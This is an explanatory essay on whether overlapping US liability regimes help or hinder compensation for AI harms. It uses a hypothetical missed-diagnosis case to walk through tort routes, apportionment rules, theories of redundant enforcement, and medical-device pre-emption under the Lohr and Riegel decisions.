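# Do overlapping liability regimes make AI harms more or less likely to be compensated?

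## How an injured person gets paid, and where legal routes overlap

A person harmed by an AI system may have several ways to seek compensation. She can sue the developer, which built the system, or the deployer, which used it or offered it to others. A government agency may also order the seller to give refunds. Each route belongs to a liability regime, a body of rules on who must pay for a kind of harm, what must be proved, and which court or agency decides. Regimes overlap when two or more apply to the same harm, or when two or more authorities have power over it. A harm falls into a gap when no regime leads to payment in practice, even if a rule formally covers it.

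In the United States, most of these rules belong to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law is largely state law, and judges developed much of it case by case before legislatures began to amend it. The rules therefore vary by state, and the same injury can bring full compensation in one state and none in another.

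### One injury, four possible defendants

In a hypothetical case, Ruth goes to a hospital with a two-month cough. The hospital runs her chest scan through an AI tool that flags possible tumours. The tool marks the scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees and sends her home. Eleven months later, another hospital finds a lung tumour that was already visible on the first scan. She now needs much harsher treatment, and her losses total $100,000.

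She has four possible defendants: the radiologist who signed off the scan, the hospital that chose the tool, the software company that developed it, and the data supplier that sold the company labelled scans for that purpose. She cannot sue the tool itself, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can neither bear legal fault nor compensate anyone (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*).

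Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe a real case close to hers, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A heart-screening program wrongly gave a result of "normal" for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer. It did so because the developer's licence, which the plaintiffs had no part in writing, left the final decision to the physicians, and because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

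### What each route requires

Negligence is the default claim. Ruth must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law recognises that kind of injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

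The claim against the radiologist is for malpractice, and the court will look at what other specialists would have done with the same scan. Mello and Guha note that it is hard to prove a doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient, because AI tools work better on some groups of patients than on others. But courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, according to Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a society of surgeons. The hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, though that claim is harder if the radiologist is an outside contractor, as many hospital doctors are. The hospital may also have been negligent itself if it failed to vet the tool, install updates or withdraw a tool that was performing badly. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for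 AI Agents* that the developer must build reliable software and give users adequate instructions.

Product liability looks easier because Ruth does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. This "strict" liability took hold from the 1960s and made recovery substantially easier, though many states have passed laws limiting it since the 1980s (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014).

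The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law courts often follow, recognises three kinds of defect. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the definitions:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was. Ruth's hospital might have received a corrupted copy of the software.
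- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. Perhaps the developer could have set the tool to flag fainter shadows.
- A failure to warn exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe. Perhaps the developer knew that the tool missed tumours near the heart and did not tell the hospital.

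A Texas case in the same chapter illustrates how much proof this takes. The rear axle of Tiburicio Ledesma's three-month-old Ford pickup came loose in a crash with two parked cars. Ledesma said the axle had failed first, and Ford said the crash had broken it. A jury awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court held that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

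Ruth has the same problem as Ledesma, but worse. Mello and Guha started from 803 court cases and studied 51 rulings on physical injuries from AI and other software. They found that plaintiffs struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect. Plaintiffs have to show how and why the software erred, which is hard when nobody can easily see how a model reached its output.

Strict liability, meaning liability without fault, is also narrower than it sounds. It applies to manufacturing defects, but most wrong outputs come from the way a developer trained the system. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that courts usually treat such errors as design defects, under a test that resembles negligence. Ruth's negligence claim and her design-defect claim against the developer would then depend on much the same evidence. Herbosch proposes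 treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it, but no established case law supports this yet.

Ruth may not get that far, because product liability covers only products and courts have often regarded software as a service. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the most common answer so far is that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one. Herbosch expects courts to count AI systems as products, and they may well do so, as the European Union already has by directive. But in a state whose courts have not decided, Ruth's lawyer has to show that the AI system is a product before the court considers the tumour.

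The data supplier is probably the hardest defendant to hold liable. It sold scans to the developer and never dealt with Ruth. To win in negligence, she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care and that its wrong labels caused the miss, rather than the developer's use of them or failure to check them.

Sector rules govern one industry, which usually has its own regulator. For a diagnostic tool, that regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Suppose the developer changed the tool without getting a required clearance. Ruth cannot sue over that breach alone, because private parties have no right to enforce the federal food, drug and device statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2014) explains. She may still be able to use the breach in a negligence suit. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat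 the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, provided the statute aims to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. Sector rules can also bar her claim through pre-emption, in which a higher-level law displaces the lower-level law the claim relies on.

Under regulator-ordered redress, Ruth has nothing to prove because the agency does that, but she has no control over whether it acts. The U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* allows the FDA to order the maker of a device to repair it, replace it or refund its price. The FDA must first find that the device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and that a warning would not be enough. It must also find reasonable grounds to believe that the maker did not properly design or manufacture the device by the standards of the time, and that careless installation or use by others did not cause the risk. None of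 these remedies would pay Ruth, because the hospital bought the tool and would get any refund. The FDA can also order the maker to notify people at risk, so she might get a letter, which may be the first she hears of a fault in the tool.

Ruth's remaining route is a contract claim, for which she would have to prove a promise, a breach and a resulting loss. Hospitals seldom promise a correct diagnosis. She has no contract with the developer, but the terms of the hospital's contract with it still affect her, as happened to the plaintiffs in *Sampson*. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain for indemnity clauses, under which one firm agrees to cover the other's liability. The developer would pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse. Such a clause shifts costs between defendants but does not by itself give Ruth a claim. A clause requiring the developer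 to carry a minimum amount of insurance would be more useful to her.

### The steps a claim must pass

Whichever route she takes, Ruth's claim has to pass the same six steps, and a failure at any one of them ends it.

Somebody has to notice the harm. A late cancer diagnosis looks like bad luck, and Ruth may never learn that software read her scan. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

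Then she has to show what caused the harm. She already had the tumour when the tool was used, so her claim depends on how much an earlier diagnosis would have changed. Suppose it would have given her a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The usual standard requires that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so she recovers nothing. Some courts in malpractice cases instead apply a "loss of chance" rule and multiply the whole loss by the probability, which gives her 40,000 dollars. Herbosch suggests extending that rule to other AI cases.

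A liability rule must also cover the type of harm. Ruth's harm is covered because she suffered bodily injury. If the tool had instead raised a false alarm and she had only paid for a needless test, she would have a pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, and product liability excludes it.

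Next she needs a court that will hear her claim. Pre-emption, a missed filing deadline, or an arbitration clause that sends the dispute to a private arbitrator can each prevent that. She then has to prove her claim, which in a case like this requires expert witnesses. Federal judges screen experts' qualifications and methods before they may testify, so a claimant who cannot pay for good experts risks losing early.

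Finally, the defendant must be able to pay. A judgment against a small software company with no insurance may be worth very little. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and those that don't can take years or even decades. The steps still matter in a settlement, because each side values the claim by guessing which step it would fail at.

### Dividing the bill

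Suppose that Ruth passes every step. The jury assigns 60 per cent of the blame to the developer, 30 per cent to the hospital (including the radiologist's share), and 10 per cent to Ruth, who ignored a letter telling her to come back if the cough continued. How much she receives then depends on her state's apportionment rules.

Comparative fault reduces her payment by her own share of the blame, so she may recover $90,000 of her $100,000. The older rule of contributory negligence would give her nothing. A chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018, updated June 2026) lists four states and the District of Columbia where a claimant who is even 1 per cent at fault generally recovers nothing.

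Separate rules determine how much Ruth can collect from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole 90,000 dollars from either one. Under several liability, each owes only its own share, which is 60,000 dollars for the developer and 30,000 for the hospital. If both can pay, she gets the same total under either rule. If the developer goes bankrupt, she can still collect the full 90,000 from the hospital under joint and several liability, but only 30,000 from it under several liability.

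| Rule | Ruth receives if both can pay | Ruth receives if the developer has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000, all from the hospital |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51 per cent at fault | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

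The compromise in the third row is common, but it doesn't help Ruth, because the only defendant who owes the full sum is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays everything and can then seek the developer's 60,000 dollars through a claim for contribution. State statutes govern these claims in most states, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018). If the developer can't pay, the hospital loses the 60,000 dollars, whereas under several liability the patient does.

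People disagree about which result is fairer. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* records the complaint that joint and several liability is harsh because one defendant may pay more than its share. The law firm Kennedys gives the usual reply, that it is worse to leave an innocent victim with nothing than to burden a slightly guilty defendant who has the money. Kennedys also reports that every state once had joint and several liability, but most now have modified versions. Arkansas has switched entirely to several liability, according to the American Medical Association (2026). Jurors who set the percentages of fault normally won't know how those percentages affect what the victim can collect, because American evidence rules generally treat a defendant's ability to pay as irrelevant to fault.

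### One loss, one payment

Ruth can recover her 100,000 dollar loss only once, even if she proves both negligence and a design defect against the developer. Compensatory damages aim to make the victim whole, and a second payment would leave her better off than before the injury. If the hospital settles early, courts will usually subtract either the sum it paid or its share of the fault from what the developer owes.

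The FDA's refund power is subject to a written version of this rule. A maker that obeys an FDA order remains liable under other law, but a court that awards damages for economic loss must take into account the value of whatever the claimant received under the order. A refund does not reduce damages for separate losses, such as pain caused by a faulty device. Where a court allows punitive damages, they are added to compensation because their purpose is to punish. An extra route can therefore raise Ruth's chance of being fully compensated, but it cannot increase the amount of compensation she is due.

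### Three kinds of overlap

Several legal theories may apply to one defendant. Ruth can sue the developer for negligence, defective design and failure to warn in a single complaint. She can also sue the hospital for not telling her about the AI tool. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, notes that patients can add informed-consent claims like this one to malpractice claims. Extra theories help when the obstacle is legal, such as when a court decides that software is not a product, but not when the defendant cannot afford to pay.

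Several defendants may have contributed to one harm. If one of them goes bankrupt, Ruth can still recover all her damages from the others under joint and several liability, but only part of them under several liability. Having several defendants also lets each one blame another. The hospital will say that the developer sold a bad tool, and the developer will say that the radiologist made the final decision.

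Several authorities or courts may have power over the same events. The FDA can act against the tool, a state medical board can discipline the radiologist, and Ruth can sue. Only the lawsuit is meant to compensate her, though a regulator's findings may give her evidence she could not have afforded to gather.

### Both sides choose the forum

State laws vary so much that where a person sues can determine how much the suit is worth. Forum shopping means choosing the court, regulator or approval route expected to be most favourable. Ruth might be able to sue where she was treated or where the developer has its headquarters, and her lawyer will compare the two states' rules on joint and several liability, caps on damages and whether software counts as a product. Her choice is limited because a court in one state sometimes applies the law of another.

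Defendants do the same thing. When the two sides come from different states, a defendant can often move the case from state court to federal court. Ruth can often block the move by suing a hospital from her own state alongside the out-of-state developer, which is one reason claimants add local defendants. Long before anyone is hurt, a developer may also have a say in which approval route its product takes, and that can determine whether pre-emption later protects it. It can also write an arbitration clause into its terms of use. Such a clause would probably not bind Ruth, because she never accepted the terms, but someone who had typed the same symptoms into a chatbot at home might well have agreed to one.

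## The theory: when a second route helps and when it does harm

Redundancy is overlap in which one route can succeed after another has failed. Engineers build it into machines, and the political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that governments should value it too. His article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The plane's rudder was faulty, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

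Public administrators often had the opposite ideal, in which no two offices do the same job. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post on weapons buying, explains that without such overlap, every step must be very reliable for the whole process to work. The post credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the alternative, which is to add spare parts so that the whole still works when one part breaks. That is usually cheaper than perfecting each part. Ruth's legal routes are similarly unreliable. Each can fail at any of six steps, so having another route could help her a lot.

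### What a second enforcer can correct

*Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (Clopton 2016) applies this thinking to American law, which often lets a government agency and private claimants act against the same wrongdoing. According to Clopton, a second enforcer can make up for the first one's errors, limited resources, missing information and agency costs, which arise when someone who acts on your behalf has interests of their own.

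In the simplest case, a second route can correct an error made in the first. If the FDA wrongly concluded that the tool in Ruth's hospital met the standards of the time, a jury could still find the developer negligent. A second route can also help when a regulator lacks resources. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has record caseloads and too few staff to pursue everything. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025) describes private suits as increasingly important in policing what companies disclose.

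Different enforcers also know different things. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* (Sant'Ambrogio 2018) argues that the people a rule protects can add knowledge that an agency's experts lack. Ruth knows what the hospital told her about her scan, while the FDA may have error reports from other hospitals. Agency costs arise from enforcers' motives. For example, officials may go easy on an industry they hope to work in later. *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (Dishman 2020) notes that private enforcers are too diverse and disorganised for an industry to win over in that way.

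A second enforcer doesn't help much if it resembles the first. Clopton's condition is that the enforcers be diverse, since two agencies with the same budget problem, data and lobbyists will tend to miss the same cases. In an example from Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), a Coast Guard inspection of an offshore rig may find a safety violation even if the bureau that oversees drilling fails to enforce its standards.

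Clopton distinguishes missed cases from weak outcomes. If enforcers are missing good cases, giving more enforcers the power to sue helps, though letting several sue over the same conduct may undo some of the gain. If the first enforcer tends to settle for too little, a second suit is useful, as long as the first suit doesn't block it and courts subtract what the defendant has already paid.

Lahav's *Recovering the Social Value of Jurisdictional Redundancy* defends overlap among courts on similar grounds, including fewer errors and more innovation. Overlap among courts is closer to Ruth's situation, because courts award damages. If one state's judges decide that software is not a product, another state's judges can still decide that it is, and later claimants can cite that decision.

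These arguments are about how a system ought to behave, and none is based on a count of people who received money. Whether they hold for an injured person depends on whether the routes fail for different reasons, whether one route bars another, whether anyone is responsible for dealing with the problem, and whether there is money to pay compensation. These four questions apply to any set of overlapping regimes.

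### Do the routes fail for different reasons?

Suppose Ruth has three routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of paying. (The percentages here and below are illustrations, not estimates.) If the routes are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent. The chance that at least one pays is therefore 48.8 per cent, more than double the chance with a single route.

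Legal claims are seldom that independent. Suppose instead that nobody can trace 60 per cent of harms to the AI system that caused them, because the victims never notice or the records no longer exist. In the other 40 per cent, each route independently succeeds half the time. One route alone still compensates 20 per cent of victims, as before. But three routes together now compensate only 35 per cent, because at least one succeeds in seven eighths of the traceable cases.

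A fourth route would add only 2.5 percentage points, and no number of routes could raise the figure above 40 per cent. The untraceable harms are a common-cause failure, in which the same fact makes every route fail. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives the general engineering rule that extra backups can't reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure.

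Better evidence can therefore help victims as much as extra routes can. If a record-keeping rule cut the untraceable share from 60 to 30 per cent, one route alone would pay 35 per cent of victims, the same as three routes without the rule. Three routes with the rule would pay about 61 per cent.

Ruth's negligence and design-defect claims against the developer rely on much of the same evidence, so both will probably fail if nobody recorded which version the hospital was running. Her claim that the hospital never told her about the AI tool depends on different evidence, such as consent forms and what the staff said to her. That claim may be worth less money, but it is a better backup than a second claim against the developer because it could succeed without the version record.

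Changes in the law can also defeat several routes at once. In *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation*, Bornstein examines federal statutes on matters such as discrimination and consumer protection that let both agencies and private citizens sue. Bornstein argues that recent restrictions on both kinds of suit put adequate enforcement at risk. Private suits are a poor backup for a weakened agency if courts or legislators have restricted them too.

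### Does one route bar another?

If one of the three routes bars the other two, the chance of payment falls back to 20 per cent, assuming the surviving route is as good as the ones it displaced, but it may well be worse. A new route that has a 5 per cent chance of payment and bars all the older ones leaves victims worse off than they would be without it. Pre-emption can be harsher, because a federal rule can bar a state claim without providing any compensation in its place.

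An exclusive route isn't always bad for victims, though. A scheme that paid 60 per cent of them would compensate more people than three independent routes that together paid 48.8 per cent. Whether victims are better off depends on how often the surviving route pays, and how much.

Preclusion can also bar a claim, because the final result of one case prevents a later case over the same matter. Clopton thinks that where settlements are too weak, neither the public nor the private case should preclude the other. Otherwise a defendant could settle cheaply with one enforcer and use that settlement to block a case by another.

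One route can hinder another even without a formal bar. Dishman describes how a company weighs all the claims it may face before it settles any of them. Later private claims often cost far more than the regulator's penalty, so the company fights the regulator harder or refuses to settle, which prolongs the case. The SEC and other public enforcers have responded by accepting settlements in which the company neither admits nor denies liability. These are easier to reach, but they give private claimants no admission to rely on. If an agency closed a case against Ruth's developer on those terms, she would still have to prove the defect herself, possibly years later.

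### Does anyone own the problem?

The arithmetic so far holds each enforcer's effort fixed. That is reasonable for aircraft parts, since a pump works the same whether or not there is a second one, but people might make less effort when there is another enforcer.

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this worry about guards at nuclear sites, giving three reasons why more guards can mean less security: errors that disable the whole system, shirking, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. In a reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's performance, and thinks the same is true of almost any safety-critical job in which someone must decide how many people to assign. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system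 and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, including system-wide errors. A simulation can show that such a mechanism is coherent but not how common it is among guards, let alone regulators.

Three enforcers are worse than one diligent enforcer only if each one's chance of success falls from 20 per cent to below about 7.2 per cent, because 1 − 0.928³ is almost exactly 20 per cent. If each enforcer's chance drops to 5 per cent, the victim's overall chance is 14.3 per cent, and a single diligent enforcer would have been better. If it drops only to 10 per cent, the overall chance is 27.1 per cent, and overlap still helps. Each enforcer has to lose nearly two-thirds of its effectiveness before sharing does harm, so mild slacking is not enough reason to reject overlap.

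| Assumption | Chance of payment with one route | Chance of payment with three routes |
|---|---|---|
| The routes fail independently | 20% | 48.8% |
| Nobody can trace 60% of harms | 20% | 35% |
| One route bars the other two | 20% | 20% |
| Sharing cuts each route's chance to 5% | 20% | 14.3% |

*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the legal scholar William Buzbee, offers a reason why the drop might be that large. People who share a commons, such as a pasture, may overuse it. In Buzbee's "regulatory commons", many public bodies share the opportunity to regulate, and all of them may leave it unused. A body that acts bears the cost and the political risk, while the others enjoy part of the benefit. If nothing happens, voters can't easily tell whom to blame. A problem that crosses many jurisdictions, such as urban sprawl, can therefore have many potential regulators and still go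 unregulated. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam's stronger claim that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives several agencies the same job.

Formal models are more favourable to redundancy. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled agencies that choose their own effort and may disagree with the politicians who assign their tasks. Earlier work had left out such choices. Freeman and Rossi read the result as a qualified defence of redundancy, because it can help politicians get the policy they want from agencies that prefer a different one.

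Dishman is concerned that enforcers crowd into the same cases and neglect others. American federal agencies, state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) and private lawyers have different motives, but all of them want to pursue big companies with money. An agency can build its reputation on the case, an attorney general can campaign on it, and a private lawyer can earn a large fee. Smaller frauds such as Ponzi schemes get less attention, and their victims go without compensation. Some enforcers also "piggyback" by joining or copying a case after someone else has investigated it, and if everyone expects that, nobody has much reason to investigate first.

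Dishman's argument rests mainly on incentives, with some empirical support from the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who found that states free-ride on federal enforcement against public companies in securities cases. The argument was developed for corporate fraud, where the targets are unusually rich. If the pattern carries over to AI, many parties will pursue claims against large developers (OpenAI, for one, faces parallel suits over deaths and injuries among ChatGPT users), but people harmed by a small vendor's tool may struggle to get anyone to pursue theirs.

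Freeman and Rossi think "redundancy" is a misleading name for most shared authority, because agencies that look like duplicates often have different powers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law, but the Justice Department pursues criminal penalties while the Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct. Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space", which also covers agencies that regulate different products for the same purpose, agencies with different missions that must cooperate on some task, and agencies that can each veto the same project.

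Freeman and Rossi recommend that agencies coordinate rather than merge. A review of their article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, explains that merging agencies is rarely politically feasible and would probably recreate the same problems inside larger bureaucracies. Agencies can instead consult one another, sign agreements about who does what, or write rules jointly. According to the review, the more binding tools make it easier to keep agencies to their task but also make decisions more expensive. Freeman and Rossi accept that some functions should stay separate. In American workplace safety, one agency sets and enforces the standards, while a separate commission hears the disputes so that they are decided independently.

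There is some evidence that coordination can work. Aagaard examined six cases in which the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, had overlapping powers. The two agencies managed the overlap so that each made the other's rules more effective. But we can't infer much about how often this happens from six successes involving one pair of agencies.

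Coordination would help Ruth if the FDA and the state medical board agreed on who would investigate the missed tumour, and then published findings she could use in court. But she would still have no one to pay her compensation. A judge has to decide her case independently and can't agree with the FDA on which of them should lead.

### Is there money?

Several routes often draw on the same defendant's money. Suppose the tool missed tumours in 20 patients, each of whom lost $100,000, and the developer has $1 million and no insurance. If all 20 win, they receive $50,000 each. If a regulator has already collected a $400,000 fine, they receive only $30,000 each. A claim against the hospital would help them more than a second claim against the developer, because it draws on another source of money.

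A rich defendant can pay several times for the same misconduct. Deutsche Bank was one of several banks that manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, between 2003 and 2011. Dishman reports that in 2015 it agreed to pay authorities more than $2.5 billion in penalties and surrendered profits. It later settled with 45 state attorneys general, and in 2018 it could still pay $240 million to settle a private class action, a suit brought on behalf of many people. A start-up facing penalties as large relative to its size might have had nothing left for the private plaintiffs.

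Money also determines whether anyone sues. Private lawyers bring a case only if the expected recovery exceeds the cost, as Dishman notes, so a defendant who can't pay may never face a claim. Class actions make small claims worth bringing, but the money doesn't always reach the victims. Critics complain of "sweetheart" settlements, in which the lawyers accept little for the class in return for large fees.

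### What studies of regulators can show

Most of the research on overlapping authority concerns regulators, which mainly prevent and punish harm. If a study found that two bank supervisors caught more violations than one, it would support Landau's argument about reliability, but it wouldn't show whether any customer got money back. Such findings bear on compensation only indirectly, through the early steps of a claim. For example, a second inspector might discover a fault in a diagnostic tool that Ruth would otherwise never have heard of.

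Regulators sometimes compensate people directly. Cox reports in *Public Enforcement Compensation and Private Rights* that government enforcement has returned tens of billions of dollars to consumers, investors and employees. A regulator may be the only realistic route for someone who lost $40 to an unlawful fee, because no lawyer would take such a small case on its own. But these losses are mostly financial, and a company's records often show how much it owes each person. By contrast, compensation for a late cancer diagnosis requires individual proof of what an earlier diagnosis would have changed.

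The theory of shirking also fits regulators better than it fits injured people. An agency acts for others and loses little by leaving a problem to someone else. Ruth has a strong reason to pursue her own claim, however many other bodies could act, but she depends on people who can choose whether to help. Her lawyer may want to see what the FDA finds before spending money on experts, while the FDA, with limited staff, may decide that a single missed tumour is a matter for the courts.

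## Medical devices in the United States: when federal approval bars the patient's claim

Federal pre-emption often determines whether a patient in the United States can sue the maker of a medical device. Two patients with similar injuries can have very different prospects, depending on which FDA review their devices went through.

### Three routes to market

In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress gave the FDA power to review new devices. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Examination gloves are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III. In *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, Johnson (2026) describes the three main routes to market.

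Premarket approval is the most demanding route to market and the default for Class III devices. The maker must show with scientific evidence, including clinical studies, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA reviews the design, the manufacturing methods and the label. After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

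A maker can avoid this through 510(k) clearance, which requires it to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. It may not need a clinical study to do so.

De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no similar earlier device. The FDA puts such a device in Class I or II and can set "special controls" for its type, such as performance standards or extra monitoring. Later makers can use it as the comparison device when they seek 510(k) clearance for their own.

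The 1976 law also contains a pre-emption clause, which bars states from imposing any requirement that concerns a device's safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for that device. The clause doesn't mention lawsuits, so courts had to decide whether an injury claim imposes a "requirement" and which routes to market create a federal requirement that the claim could conflict with.

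### Lohr: clearance leaves the claim open

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The maker, Medtronic, had obtained 510(k) clearance for the lead in 1982. Lohr sued in Florida for negligence and strict liability, and Medtronic argued that the pre-emption clause barred the whole case.

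In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's 510(k) clearance of a pacemaker lead did not bar Lohr's claims. On average, the FDA spent 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval. In a 510(k) review, it only compared the new device with an older one, which might itself be dangerous. The FDA had warned Medtronic that it would be misleading to present the clearance as official approval. The clearance therefore imposed no federal requirement about the lead's design that a Florida jury could contradict. Federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to the lead, but they also applied to nearly every other device, and the Court thought them too general to bar Lohr's claims.

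The Court also held that a state may award damages when a manufacturer breaches a state duty that matches a federal one. The award gives the manufacturer another reason to meet the federal requirement without adding a new one. Lawyers call a claim for such damages a parallel claim, and it is now the only kind many patients can bring.

Four of the nine justices went further, reasoning that since patients cannot sue under the federal law, Medtronic's reading would have left them with almost no remedy. They thought the FDA's refund power "of little use to injured plaintiffs", partly because the FDA rarely uses it. Five justices, however, believed that a negligence or strict liability claim could count as a state "requirement", and that view decided the next case.

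### Riegel: approval closes it

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a heavily calcified artery near his heart. The label advised against using it in such arteries and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law.

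In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court first asked whether federal law imposed requirements on the particular catheter at issue, which had premarket approval. The Court found that it did, because the FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the approved application described. The Court then asked whether the Riegels' claims rested on New York requirements that differed from the federal ones or added to them. It found that they did, because a jury that found the approved design negligent would in effect be demanding a different catheter.

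The Riegels lost by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists the claims that the ruling bars: strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labelling, distribution, sale, inspection or marketing. The ruling bars these claims only so far as they would impose requirements other than the FDA's.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, defended the result as well as the reading of the statute. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and it once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children using it survived. Scalia wrote that a jury sees the person the device injured but not the patients it helped.

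Medtronic might have won in front of a jury anyway, given what the doctor did, but the ruling didn't depend on that. The claim against Medtronic would also be barred if the doctor had followed every instruction on the label. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, because the clause concerns requirements for devices, but a doctor who did everything right would not be liable.

### What survives

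The Riegel decision left parallel claims alone, but an earlier decision, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), limits them. The plaintiffs said that hardware implanted in their spines had injured them. They sued the consultant that had helped the maker obtain 510(k) clearance, alleging that false statements to the FDA had won the clearance and that the hardware would not have been implanted without it. As Johnson explains, the Supreme Court held that the FDA has its own powers to deal with fraud against it, and that Congress meant to leave such matters to federal enforcement. This is implied pre-emption, which doesn't depend on the wording of the clause.

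A patient suing over a device with premarket approval must therefore allege that the maker broke a federal requirement, or the clause bars her claim. She must also rely on a duty that state law already imposed, or the Buckman decision bars the claim.

Suppose a wire in an approved heart device snaps. The patient could argue that the wire should have been thicker, but that claim fails because the FDA approved the thinner one. She could argue that the maker hid bad test results from the FDA, but that claim also fails because it alleges fraud on the agency. Her best argument is that the maker welded the wire at a lower temperature than the approved specification required and that the weld broke, because this would violate both the federal specification and state law's existing ban on careless manufacturing.

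She can make that argument only if she knows about the weld. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a plaintiff must show the breach of a federal requirement in her pleadings, the documents that open the case. She normally gets access to the maker's files only later. Ledesma, the driver whose axle came loose, could at least try to show a jury that his truck departed from Ford's specifications, but a device patient may have to identify the departure before she can see the specifications. Tschider concludes that it is nearly impossible to recover for injuries from extensively reviewed devices.

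Courts have not applied the test uniformly. Sreekumar and Horton, in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, cite *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), in which a federal appeals court allowed a warning claim to go ahead. The theory was that Medtronic had failed to report known risks to the FDA, as federal law required, and that Arizona law imposed a matching duty to warn. In 2018 the Arizona Supreme Court held that Arizona law contains no duty to warn the FDA. Because a parallel claim needs matching federal and state duties, that ruling removed the state-law basis for the theory in *Stengel*.

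### A heart lead and a hip

The Sprint Fidelis was a Medtronic lead that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some leads fractured, which could make the defibrillator give painful shocks for no reason or fail to give one when the patient needed it. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, four months before the Riegel decision. The lead had premarket approval, and in 2009 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the main group of lawsuits. The plaintiffs objected that they could not name the exact manufacturing requirement Medtronic had broken, because only Medtronic and the FDA had the approval file. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2010, and Medtronic agreed to a settlement the same month.

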